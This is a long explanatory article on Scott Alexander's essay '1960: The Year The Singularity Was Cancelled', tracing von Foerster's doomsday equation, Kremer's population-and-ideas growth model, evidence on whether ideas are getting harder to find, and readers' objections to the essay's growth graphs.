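# Scott Alexander's essay "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled" and its reception

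## The essay and the 1960 population equation behind it

*1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* is an essay by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, published on his blog Slate Star Codex on 22 April 2019. A singularity here is a date at which the formula for growth runs to infinity. Alexander argues that the world was heading for one through most of its history because population and technology drove each other's growth. More people had more ideas, which raised output, which fed more people. In his account, this loop broke around 1960, when people stopped having more children as they got richer. He thinks artificial intelligence could restart it by giving the world a new way to turn money into researchers. He labelled the essay "very speculative", especially its third and fourth parts, and credited most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano, an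 AI safety researcher.

The argument depends on the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it grows at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time and the quantity is finite on any date. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so doublings come faster and faster and the formula reaches infinity at a calculable date. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary world of 100 million people in AD 1, where the first doubling takes a thousand years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The last column of the table adds an exponential world for comparison.

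| Year | Each doubling takes half as long as the last | Every doubling takes 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 100 million | 100 million |
| 1000 | 200 million | 200 million |
| 1500 | 400 million | about 280 million |
| 1750 | 800 million | about 340 million |
| 1875 | 1,600 million | about 370 million |

The hyperbolic doublings take 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years, with each later doubling taking half as long as the one before. Their total never exceeds 2,000 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the year 2000. The exponential world has 400 million people by then.

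### The equation

Alexander took the idea from a real forecast, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Its lead author was Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The article (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) begins with a population in paradise, where food is unlimited and nothing kills anyone early. Births minus deaths per head are then constant, so the population grows exponentially. In real environments crowding does harm, so biologists usually assume that the growth rate falls as the population rises. This produces an S-shaped curve that levels off, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes well enough.

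For human beings the three authors turned the assumption around. Creatures that cannot communicate have to compete with one another. People can talk, and so they can form coalitions, until the whole species resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population may make a more effective coalition, in which case the growth rate a should rise with the number of people N:

a = a₀ · N^(1/k)

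The constants a₀ and k have to be estimated from the data. If k is very large, N^(1/k) barely changes as N grows, so growth is close to exponential. If k equals 1, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

The yearly increase is the growth rate times the population, or a₀ · N^(1 + 1/k). When one solves this equation, the quantity N^(−1/k) turns out to fall by the same amount every year. Anything that falls at a steady pace reaches zero on a definite date, and when N^(−1/k) is zero, N is infinite. If t₀ stands for that date, the solution is

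N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K bundles the other constants together. The authors named t₀ "doomsday".

They then collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found the best-fitting values by least squares: t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years; K = 1.79 × 10¹¹; and k = 0.99, with an error of about 0.009. The root-mean-square deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7 percent. Because k is so close to 1, the formula for world population reduces to roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. In *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983), the physicist Richard Fowler worked with an equation in which the yearly increase depends on the square of the population, which is the case k = 1.

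The doubling time follows from the solution. N doubles when (t₀ − t)^k halves, which happens when the time left before t₀ has shrunk to 2^(−1/k) of its earlier value. Doubling therefore takes (1 − 2^(−1/k)) times the time left, and for k = 0.99 that factor is 0.503, or about half. Alexander's imaginary world follows the same rule with its doomsday in 2000, so a thousand years before that date it needs 500 years to double.

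In 1960, with 67 years to go, the formula gives a doubling time of 34 years. For the start of 2016 it gives five and a half years, and for the end of 2025 about five months. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives similar figures of 30 years, five years and six months. The 1960 paper uses a somewhat smaller factor than 0.503, which does not follow from its own general formula and may account for part of the difference. From about the middle of 2025 the doubling time is shorter than a pregnancy, so the formula had to fail before its predicted date, whatever people decided about children. Alexander makes much the same point when he writes that even in the Garden of Eden a population can grow only so fast.

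### What Alexander changed in the retelling

Alexander describes his account of the paper as "loosely adapted", and his largest change is to the mechanism. In his version, each person has some chance of making a discovery that improves the economy, so a larger population advances technology faster and can then feed more people. The 1960 equations contain only the number of people and the date, with no terms for discoveries, inventors or output. The paper's reason for letting growth rise with population is its argument about coalitions.

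In the discussion that follows the fit, von Foerster and colleagues turned to technology. Because the population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions, they concluded that mankind had always developed the technology to feed itself, or had always produced enough people to master its technological tasks. They called this the principle of "adequate technology" and expected it to hold for at least three more generations. Readers could easily extend this argument to inventors, and Alexander was not the first to do so. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) already describes larger crowds producing more inventors, who produce more technology. The mathematician Sarah Hart, in *News just in* (2026), likewise takes the paper's point to be human ingenuity, the advantage that people have over bacteria.

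A close match between the curve and the data is evidence that growth accelerated in roughly this way, but it cannot show that the technological loop was the cause. Any process that makes the growth rate rise in proportion to the population will produce the same curve, whether it works through inventors, trade, cities or medicine. Evidence for the technological loop therefore has to come from elsewhere.

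The essay also overstates how far back the data go. Alexander writes that the equation matched population almost perfectly "from the Stone Age" to von Foerster's own day, but the paper's 24 estimates begin at AD 0. Its figures for earlier times are extrapolations, which von Foerster and his colleagues offered as "fun". Running the formula backwards, they got 200,000 people a million years ago and a single "Adam" some 200 billion years ago, far beyond any estimate of the age of the universe.

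One passage in the essay has a close forerunner in the paper. Alexander claims that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian who extrapolated the growth of the world economy would each have dated the singularity to the early 21st century. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that, with the paper's population formula and the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They said simple calculations would show this, but did not include the calculations. Their claim is more modest than Alexander's, since he allows his forecasters an error of only "a century or two".

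### When the population left the curve

Alexander writes that the equation last held in 1960, the year it was published, and that population left its hyperbolic path in 1961. The table compares the formula's value for the start of each year with the United Nations' estimate of world population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Actual population against the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
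| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8 percent above |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13 percent above |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6 percent above |
| 1995 | 5.8 | 5.8 | about equal |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10 percent below |
| 2019 | 23 | 7.8 | two-thirds below |

For more than thirty years after publication, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Press figures from the time agree. A Reuters report in The Press, *'Doomsday'* (1966), put world population at 3,375 million, while the formula gives about 3,100 million. That report concerned another scientist, Robert White-Stevens, who gave the same date for "standing room only". By the summer of 1994 the two figures were almost equal, with about 5.6 billion in Moffett (1994) and 5.7 billion from the formula. Three years later, Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) put the population at 5.8 billion, half a billion fewer than the formula predicted.

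*Science* published more on the question while population was still ahead of the curve. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. Population was indeed ahead in 1987, when it reached five billion and the formula gave about 4.7 billion. In 2010, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, found that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, the halfway point to doomsday, but that the model no longer fitted once all the data since 1960 were added. Willms turned to curves that level off at a carrying capacity. A modelling tutorial, *End of the world in 2026?*, keeps the hyperbola but moves doomsday to around 2100. With k at 1.17, this curve also fits the later figures reasonably well, which suggests that a good fit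 to a hyperbola may not make it a reliable forecast.

Alexander's date looks more accurate for the growth rate than for the size of the population. To stay on the formula's curve, the population had to grow by 1.5 percent a year in 1960, 1.9 percent in 1975 and 2.7 percent in 1990. The UN figures imply an average of 2.0 percent between 1960 and 1975, then 1.8 percent up to 1990 and 1.5 percent in the 1990s. Growth had peaked in the 1960s, as Shendruk notes, and then fell while the rate required by the formula kept rising. But the population was already above the curve by then and stayed above it until the mid-1990s. The date 1960 is therefore about 35 years too early for when the population fell below the curve, but only a few years too early for the end of acceleration, which is what the essay's argument depends on.

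### 13 November 2026

Around 8.3 billion people were alive on November 13, 2026, according to the United Nations figure that *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) had cited a month earlier. Even with doomsday at the late end of the formula's margin of error, in 2032, and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the real number.

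Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the choice of day was a joke, since the estimate could be off by five and a half years either way. By coincidence, the equation's result, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November.

It is harder to settle how much of the rest was a joke. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, which appeared soon after the paper, reported that von Foerster did not believe in an infinite population and wanted to make a case for birth control. The historian Alan MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that he had trained as a magician and never broke character in print. The famous line that our descendants will not starve but "be squeezed to death" originally had them choking.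 Von Foerster wrote a withering reply to one letter in *Science* before he learned that the letter was a joke. MacEachern does not claim to know von Foerster's full intention.

Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, is more confident, partly because he had discussed the paper with von Foerster. He was answering "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", a commentary by Javier Birchenall that *Science* published for the anniversary. Rocha argues that the commentary overlooked the irony in von Foerster's paper. He says von Foerster's larger point was that extrapolation fails in systems that can adapt and regulate themselves.

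In the paper's last section, von Foerster and colleagues urged people to build their own control on population growth, a "peoplo-stat", rather than wait for some outside force to stop it. This would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult and mentioned proposals then in circulation, including legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. According to Shendruk, the global birth rate today is roughly half what it was in 1960. Cohen told Gibbs in an interview that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, in which a larger population always grows faster.

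## How population and ideas drove each other, and why the loop broke

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander explains the loop with an imaginary island where everyone lives on coconuts and the trees can feed only 100 people. If the islanders have too many children, some of them starve until 100 are left. When somebody finds a way to farm enough coconuts for 200, the population soon grows to 200, and each person eats about as much as before. If they learn to fish, the population may run into the thousands.

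The islanders are in a Malthusian trap, named after the economist Thomas Malthus. Extra output feeds extra people, so income per person stays near subsistence. Alexander's historical example is England, where plague struck in 1348 and kept returning. For about a century, incomes rose as the population fell, because the survivors had more land each. When the population recovered between 1450 and 1550, incomes fell again.

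One reader, Matthias, doubted that this mechanism is enough. He cited a paper in which Lemin Wu argues that living standards should have risen anyway if the technology for making luxuries improved faster than the technology for producing food. Wu accepts that living standards stagnated and disputes only the usual explanation. The loop depends only on the stagnation, so this objection leaves it largely unaffected.

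The trap becomes a loop because 200 islanders should make discoveries about twice as often as 100, so the next improvement comes sooner and the population grows faster than before.

### From the island to an equation

Let Y be output, N the number of people and A the level of technology. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last:

Y = A · N^α, with α below 1

Output per person is then A · N^(α−1), which falls as N rises. In the Malthusian trap it always returns to the same subsistence level, so any improvement in A lets N rise until the gain per person is gone. If N' and A' stand for the yearly changes, the two growth rates are related by

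N'/N = (A'/A) / (1 − α)

If α is two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people. On the coconut island, an extra worker adds nothing, so α is zero and the population grows as fast as productivity.

The other half of the loop is the production of ideas. If each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many other people there are, technology grows at a rate proportional to the population:

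A'/A = g · N

Here g is research productivity per person. This step relies on what economists call the nonrivalry of ideas: one farmer's use of a new method leaves it available to every other farmer, so an invention costs no more to make for a million users than for ten. Putting the two halves together gives

N'/N = g/(1 − α) · N

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is hyperbolic growth, with the exponent k in von Foerster's formula equal to 1.

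This is the simple version of a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which a reader called cole_haus pointed out in the comments. Kremer's model, published in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), includes inventors, which von Foerster's equation leaves out.

Other readers objected that economists had already developed the essay's ideas. One, posting as Anon., wrote that Alexander had "more or less reinvented endogenous growth theory", which explains technological progress by what people do in the economy instead of taking it as given. Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize for his work on it. Another reader, tvt35cwm, recommended Oded Galor's unified growth theory, which covers both the Malthusian trap and modern growth. They were right that economists came first. Kremer built on Romer and on a similar 1988 model by Ronald Lee, and he credited Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon with the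 idea that more people means more potential inventors. But this earlier work counts only against the essay's originality, and if anything it makes the mechanism more credible.

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1990. The growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for every extra billion people. Population alone accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 percent once he gave longer periods more weight. Growth was already speeding up before the modern era, from 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073 percent a year between AD 1 and 1600. The early figures rest on archaeology and may be far off, though growth was certainly tiny. In some of Kremer's tests, the relationship disappears for a time after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

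A good fit doesn't rule out other causes. For instance, technology might have accelerated its own growth, with population merely following. Kremer calculated that for this to reproduce the population figures, each doubling of technology would have to make technological growth about eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but there was no such acceleration.

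### Societies without contact

Kremer also looked for regions where the loop had run separately. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island nearby. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have advanced faster. The table gives Kremer's figures for about 1500, shortly after Columbus restored contact between the two largest regions.

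| Region | Land, million km² | People, millions | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | the most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | hunting and gathering |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | no boomerangs, spear-throwers or bone tools |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | inhabitants had died out |

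The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect, the chance of this match would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. This assumes that every order was equally likely, which favors the theory, because a larger landmass may also have more useful plants and animals. When a reader mentioned this comparison in the comments, Alexander linked it to Jared Diamond's view of Eurasia as one big intermingling system, with small isolated pockets elsewhere.

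Kremer's model fits the ranking better than the exact numbers. When he set it to match the Old World's population density, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, less than a sixth of his estimate for 1500. This match also required a value of g/(1 − α) about six times the one implied by his world data.

Kremer took his account of Tasmania from Diamond's essay *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* (Discover, 1993), which describes the longest isolation known in human history. The Tasmanians invented less than other people, and archaeologists have found that they also lost the skill of making bone tools. Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) quotes an account of a mathematical model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who concluded that the island's population, about 4,000 in the 18th century, had at some point become too small to pass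 complex skills from one generation to the next. This supports the view that population size affects technology, but through a mechanism missing from Kremer's simple equation, in which technology can never decline.

### Which people count

Alexander writes that most technological advances come from a few advanced countries. A reader called vV_Vv thought this contradicted the loop, and asked why, if ideas depend on population, a billion people in the rich world invent more than the other 6.5 billion, and why plague-ridden 17th-century Britain invented more than India. Another reader, Terrail, thought this was a good point and suggested that investment in innovation matters far more than total population. A third, Clutzy, observed that Africa's population had exploded with the help of technology from elsewhere, without an explosion of African technology. Alexander did not reply to any of them.

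Kremer's paper contains part of an answer. He writes that Belgium is rich because it can use technology invented in other countries, so its own small population hardly matters. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, makes the same point about Luxembourg and Singapore in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021). He warns against applying such models to single countries, since ideas cross borders.

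That explains how a small country can be rich, but vV_Vv was asking who does the inventing. Kremer allows research productivity to rise with income, so a poor country may have many people but few inventions. In the Malthusian trap, income per person barely changed over the centuries, so each person's chance of inventing something stayed about the same and total invention grew with population. Once incomes diverged, world population became a poor measure of the number of inventors. The number of researchers is a better measure for the period since 1960.

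Another reader, Urstoff, noted that China had been the most populous country for at least two thousand years but had produced few of the major advances in farming and industry of the last 500. He also wondered how people living at subsistence would find time to invent anything. Alexander answered only the point about China, saying that it had been technologically ahead for most of history and calling Europe's later lead "really mysterious". He mentioned two popular explanations: that Europeans married later and so had fewer, better-educated children, and that their smaller population encouraged them to invent labour-saving machines.

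Both explanations are a problem for the loop, since in each of them having fewer people helps invention. Kremer argues that institutions and other local differences can outweigh population when one compares countries or looks at short periods, while his claim concerns the whole world over thousands of years. This is reasonable, but it means the history of any single country is weak evidence for or against the model.

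### Why more output stopped bringing more people

Alexander gives two reasons why population stopped growing hyperbolically. One is the biological limit on births. The other is the demographic transition, in which death rates fall as a country develops, birth rates fall later, and higher income then no longer leads to more children. Alexander describes couples who began to consider college fees and maternity leave and chose to have few children or none.

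The timing suggests that the demographic transition broke the loop. In Kremer's figures, world population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. Steve Sailer, a reader of the essay, recalled Benjamin Franklin's claim in a 1750s essay that the American colonies were doubling their population every 20 or 25 years through births alone. That is 2.8 to 3.5 percent a year, and von Foerster's formula did not require growth that fast until the 1990s. The limit on how fast people can reproduce would have stopped the curve eventually, but people began having fewer children about thirty years before that.

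In Kremer's fuller model, population takes time to respond to better technology because humans reproduce slowly. While technology improves gradually, population keeps up and income per person stays near subsistence. As technology accelerates, population falls behind and income per person starts to rise. Beyond a certain income, people have fewer children, and population growth slows. The income growth that the loop produces therefore ends it, without requiring famine or environmental collapse. Kremer took the link between high income and low fertility from earlier studies, and his model does not explain it.

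Explanations for the fall in birth rates differ. Kremer mentions higher wages, which mean parents give up more income when they spend time on children, as well as more education and better pay for women. A reader called Brett was sceptical of Alexander's version because birth rates had also fallen in countries without heavy industry. He put more weight on lower child mortality and reliable contraception. Whatever the cause, the loop broke because extra output no longer led to a larger population.

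Much of it went into machines. Alexander describes tractors as a way of increasing the effective population faster than people could have children, with one great drawback: "tractors can't invent things." On the coconut island, every new person might discover something. A tractor replaces the labour of several farmhands but adds no inventor, so it raises Y without raising the N in A'/A = g · N. The remark is a little too strong, since microscopes and computers make researchers more productive, but these machines still needed researchers to use them.

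### What a steady population does to growth

From this Alexander concludes that if the population stays the same, by which he means only that it isn't growing hyperbolically, the growth rate should stay the same too. This follows from A'/A = g · N if N is constant. But if the population grows exponentially, the same equation implies that the rate of technological growth rises every year. World population has almost tripled since 1960, so by this equation technology should be advancing almost three times as fast as it was then.

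It did not speed up in the United States. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, found that American income per person grew by 2.20 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s and by 1.74 percent after 1970. Jones had made the general case earlier. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that many models of the time predicted faster growth from a larger research effort and that the record of industrialised economies contradicted them. He proposed a modified version of Romer's model, with an equation for ideas that can be written as

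A' = δ · A^φ · N^λ

N is now the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how researchers affect one another. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work and may exceed 1 if they learn from each other. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 1, a given number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help with new ones, but that percentage falls as technology advances. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so the same number of researchers improves technology by a smaller absolute amount each year.

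Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

A'/A = δ · N^λ / A^(1−φ)

With φ below 1, the denominator grows as technology improves. The growth rate can stay constant only if the numerator grows just as fast, and for that the number of researchers has to keep rising. If it rises at a rate n, long-run growth in technology is

λn / (1 − φ)

If λ = 1 and φ = −1, technology grows by 2 percent a year when the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year. If the number of researchers then stops growing (n = 0), technological growth gradually falls towards zero, reaching 1 percent after 25 years and half a percent after 75. Technology still improves, but its first doubling takes 75 years and the next takes another 300. At a steady 2 percent, every doubling would take about 35 years.

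Alexander's claim therefore depends on φ. If φ is 1, a constant population gives steady growth and a growing one gives accelerating growth. If φ is below 1, steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. So no single value of φ gives steady growth for both a constant population and a steadily growing one. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, explains that population size in models of this kind affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income.

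Alexander mentions only in an aside that people pick the low-hanging fruit first and progress gets harder. He even expects some stagnation as population growth slows in the advanced countries, but he leaves out the increasing difficulty of finding ideas when he discusses what a steady population implies.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

A reader called Eponymous wrote that world population had kept growing since 1960 and that the share of people working in research had "sky-rocketed", and asked why growth had not accelerated. Nobody replied, but a φ below 1 would explain it, because the extra researchers would have been needed just to keep growth going.

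The best-known evidence for this is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with results across industries, products and firms. For decades the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Bloom and colleagues found that maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Jones reports that productivity growth in the American economy as a whole was stable or falling while the number of researchers rose greatly. With λ at 1, he puts φ at about −2 for the whole economy, while his figures for computer chips imply about 0.8.

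Jones also estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20 percent of American growth since 1950. The rest came from more education, a better allocation of people and resources, and a rising share of people in research around the world. None of these can increase forever, so he thinks growth could slow markedly. He also sees forces that could offset the slowdown, including the entry into research of talented people kept out by underdevelopment in China and India and by barriers to women. On this account, growth has stayed fairly steady since 1960 because research expanded faster than the population, not because a steady population produces steady growth.

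Growth can accelerate as it once did even if ideas get harder to find. Kremer shows that in the Malthusian trap, the growth rate of population is proportional to N raised to the power λ − (1 − α)(1 − φ), and any positive power still takes population to infinity at a finite date. With α at two-thirds, λ = 1 and φ = −1, the power is one-third. With φ at −2, it is zero, and growth would be only exponential. But Kremer also considers an economy that uses capital and in which land earns only a tenth of output, and there the power is 0.7 even with φ at −2. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short forum post, describes the history similarly, saying that ideas do get harder to find but people's ability to find them has generally improved faster.

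Later work has supported the main finding of Bloom and colleagues but disputed what it means. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews their evidence alongside other studies and also finds that improvements take increasing research effort in a range of fields. The blog Nintil cites a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, who used the same method outside the United States and got similar results. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* instead suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

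The newest challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that firms were getting more patents for each unit of research spending. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth held fairly steady, but the growth not explained by patents declined. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since a firm can patent small improvements as well as large ones. But if the finding holds for ideas in general, φ may be closer to 1 than Jones's estimate. That would support Alexander's claim that a constant population gives steady growth, but it would also bring back Eponymous's question, because the great increase in researchers should then have made growth faster.

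## What the growth graphs show, and what readers objected

Alexander supports his claim that the economy left its growth path at the same time as the population with a graph of how long gross world product (GWP) took to double. GWP is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The horizontal axis counts the years before 2020. Both axes are logarithmic, so the step from 10 to 100 takes up as much room as the step from 100 to 1,000. One reader on Slate Star Codex, baconbits9, read from the graph that GWP took about 10,000 years to double ten thousand years ago, 500 years a thousand years ago and 30 years a century ago. The points lie close to a straight line until about 1960, when the doubling time stops falling.

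Hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line on these axes because the doubling time is always the same fraction of the time left before infinity, about half in von Foerster's formula. Alexander's claim that an economist in any era could have forecast the singularity depends on this line.

Alexander also took from Christiano the claim that the Industrial Revolution did not break the trend. On an ordinary graph, output follows the shape of a hyperbola, almost flat for thousands of years and then shooting up around 1800, so the sudden rise need not mean that something new had begun. Alexander found no kink in the doubling times at the Industrial Revolution. On this view, total output stayed on its old path, and the only change was that it went to raising income per person instead of feeding more people.

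Alexander himself called the idea "fascinating and provocative" but said it depended on eyeballing heavily transformed graphs and dismissing many outliers. When he plotted the British figures another way, it was much less obvious that the Industrial Revolution had changed the trend in income per person but not in total output. British output fits a hyperbola only from about 1650 to 1850. He attributed the poor fit before then to plague and afterwards to the demographic transition, although elsewhere in the essay he puts Britain's departure from the hyperbola at around 1900.

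### Output calculated from population

The numbers behind the graph come from the economist Bradford De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), which combines Kremer's estimates of world population with estimates of output per person. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) names only one other serious attempt to measure long-run world economic growth, the Maddison Project.

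Robert Jones, a reader of the essay, looked up De Long's paper and found that it contained no data on output before 1820. De Long had observed how output per person moved with population growth between the early 19th century and the Second World War, and had projected that relationship back through history. Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of the paper, *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*, describes its figures for output per person as "largely-Malthusian". Jones concluded that the essay's argument was circular, because De Long had assumed a link between population and output and Alexander was using the result to show that the link existed.

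Alexander conceded that De Long's figures alone could not prove Malthus right or show that population growth caused economic growth. But he thought other evidence had already settled the Malthusian question, and said he had only meant that economic growth looked hyperbolic until 1960, as one would expect if population drove it. Jones replied that even this went too far, since before 1820 only population looked hyperbolic. He also questioned extending a trend backwards from 1820 and then remarking on the absence of a break at the Industrial Revolution. Another reader, Christophe Biocca, agreed that the earlier figures would fit the later trend whatever the economy had really done.

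Jones was right, but his objection weakens the claim about the Industrial Revolution more than the claim about the long acceleration. If income per person barely changed before 1800, output and population grew at nearly the same rate, so population is a reasonable stand-in for output. But then the older part of the graph is Kremer's population series in different units and adds no independent evidence.

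Jones also noticed that Alexander had used De Long's series without the correction for new goods, which De Long preferred to include. A reader called moridinamael raised the problem behind that correction, pointing out that the wealthiest monarch of 1750 could not have bought a refrigerator at any price. Counting the value of new goods raises estimated growth in the centuries when most of them appeared, so leaving it out may make the Industrial Revolution look smaller than it was.

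### The choice of 2020

Alexander used 2020, "a random year", as the reference point for his logarithmic time axis to avoid negative numbers. A reader called orthonormal objected that this choice made recent growth look worse than it was. With 2050 instead, orthonormal argued, the trend might be continuing, and the very fast growth after the Second World War would be a temporary outlier. Another reader, droodman, made a similar point. Judging by the username, this may be David Roodman, who wrote *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). A third reader replotted the data with 2050 and 2100 and found that a straight line could pass through nearly all the recent points.

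The logarithmic scale stretches the years just before the chosen date. If that date is 2020, 1960 is 60 years away and 2000 is 20 years away, a ratio of three to one. With 2100 as the date, they are 140 and 100 years away, a ratio of 1.4. The table gives the distance between 1960 and 2000 on the axis, in units of one power of ten. The last column is based on the assumption that the economy was doubling every 15 years in 1960 and was on a hyperbola that reached infinity on the chosen date.

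| Date on the axis | Distance from 1960 to 2000 | Doubling time required in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.48 | 5 years |
| 2050 | 0.26 | 8 years |
| 2100 | 0.15 | 11 years |

According to Roodman, the economy took 19 years to double after 2000, so using a later date shrinks the shortfall but doesn't remove it. The remaining shortfall could still be the outlier that orthonormal described, if growth around 1960 was abnormally fast, but we can't tell from the graph alone.

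Alexander answered the criticism of his axis by linking to a graph of Christiano's that has the logarithm of output on the horizontal axis and so needs no end date. Von Foerster's equation, with GWP (Y) in place of population, g for the growth rate and b for 1/k, becomes

g = a · Y^b

and gives a doubling time that falls along a straight line on that graph as Y rises. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots De Long's figures this way and puts b between 0.5 and 0.75. Growth falls well behind the trend in the 20th century, and over the last fifty years the acceleration reverses. The slowdown therefore doesn't depend on the choice of 2020, though its apparent size in Alexander's graph does.

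### Could a Roman have forecast it?

The choice of 2020 matters more for the claim about forecasters. Any straight line that slopes downward towards the present on Alexander's axes will approach a doubling time of zero in 2020, because the axis ends there. If the axis ended in 2100, the line would approach zero in 2100. Testing the claim requires a separate estimate, for each era, of the date when the doubling time would reach zero.

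AI Impacts used De Long's figures to project when growth would reach infinity. Growth between about AD 1 and 500 gave a date between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 gave about 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 gave the late 20th century. These dates are closer together than one might expect, though 1700 is three centuries too early to fit Alexander's account. But the calculation appears to use a value of b estimated from the whole record, most of which a Roman could not have known.

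He would also have needed extraordinarily good statistics. On a hyperbola, the time left before infinity is

1 / (b · g)

With b at 0.5 and growth at 1 percent a year, the predicted singularity is 200 years away. A forecaster who underestimates the growth rate by 10 percent will overestimate the remaining time by about 11 percent. That error would be more than two centuries for a Roman in AD 1, with some 2,000 years to go, and more than four centuries for an Egyptian in 2000 BC. A reader called eterevsky thought that even in the Middle Ages nobody would have had enough data to make the forecast, and doubted that it was possible in the 19th century.

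One reader, baconbits9, pointed out that if output ten thousand years ago was doubling every 6,000 years instead of every 10,000, the slope of the early points changes, and the graph begins to suggest a new era starting around the birth of Christ. Modern estimates of early growth are far too inaccurate to tell those two rates apart.

The graphs also leave out periods of decline. AI Impacts says this about its own version. For a separate graph of income per person, which he called "really sketchy", Alexander removed every decline and plotted only how quickly the increases came. Biocca went back to De Long's figures and calculated yearly growth rates. These still showed the overall acceleration and the slowdown after 1960, but they also showed centuries of zero or negative growth. By the essay's standard, he wrote, one could say that the singularity was cancelled in AD 200, in 1250 and in 1340,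 and each time the trend later resumed. Sixty years of disappointing growth are therefore weak evidence of a permanent change. The demographic transition is better evidence because it gives a reason for this slowdown to last.

### Growth in separate modes

Two decades before the essay, the economist Robin Hanson interpreted nearly the same data differently. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he modified De Long's series to reflect newer estimates of prehistoric population and fitted it with three successive modes of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. In each mode, the economy grew about a hundred times faster than in the one before, and world output multiplied by a few hundred.

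A simplified example shows how this can look like a hyperbola. Suppose that industry makes up 1 percent of an economy and grows by 4 percent a year, while the other 99 percent grows by 0.1 percent. At first the whole economy grows by about 0.14 percent a year. After about 120 years, industry makes up half of output and total growth is about 2 percent. After another 120, industry makes up 99 percent and total growth is close to 4 percent. The total growth rate rises smoothly for more than two centuries and then stays constant, although each part of the economy grows at a constant rate throughout. On this reading, constant growth in recent decades needs no special explanation, because it is expected once the transition is complete.

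Hanson did not expect the growth rate to stay constant, however. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a short summary from that June, he wrote that the current mode doubled the economy every 15 years and might give way within about fifty years to one with a doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of his longer paper mentions a doubling time of days. Even if Alexander was wrong about the hyperbola, Hanson's reading would not support the essay's "constant, boring 2% GDP growth".

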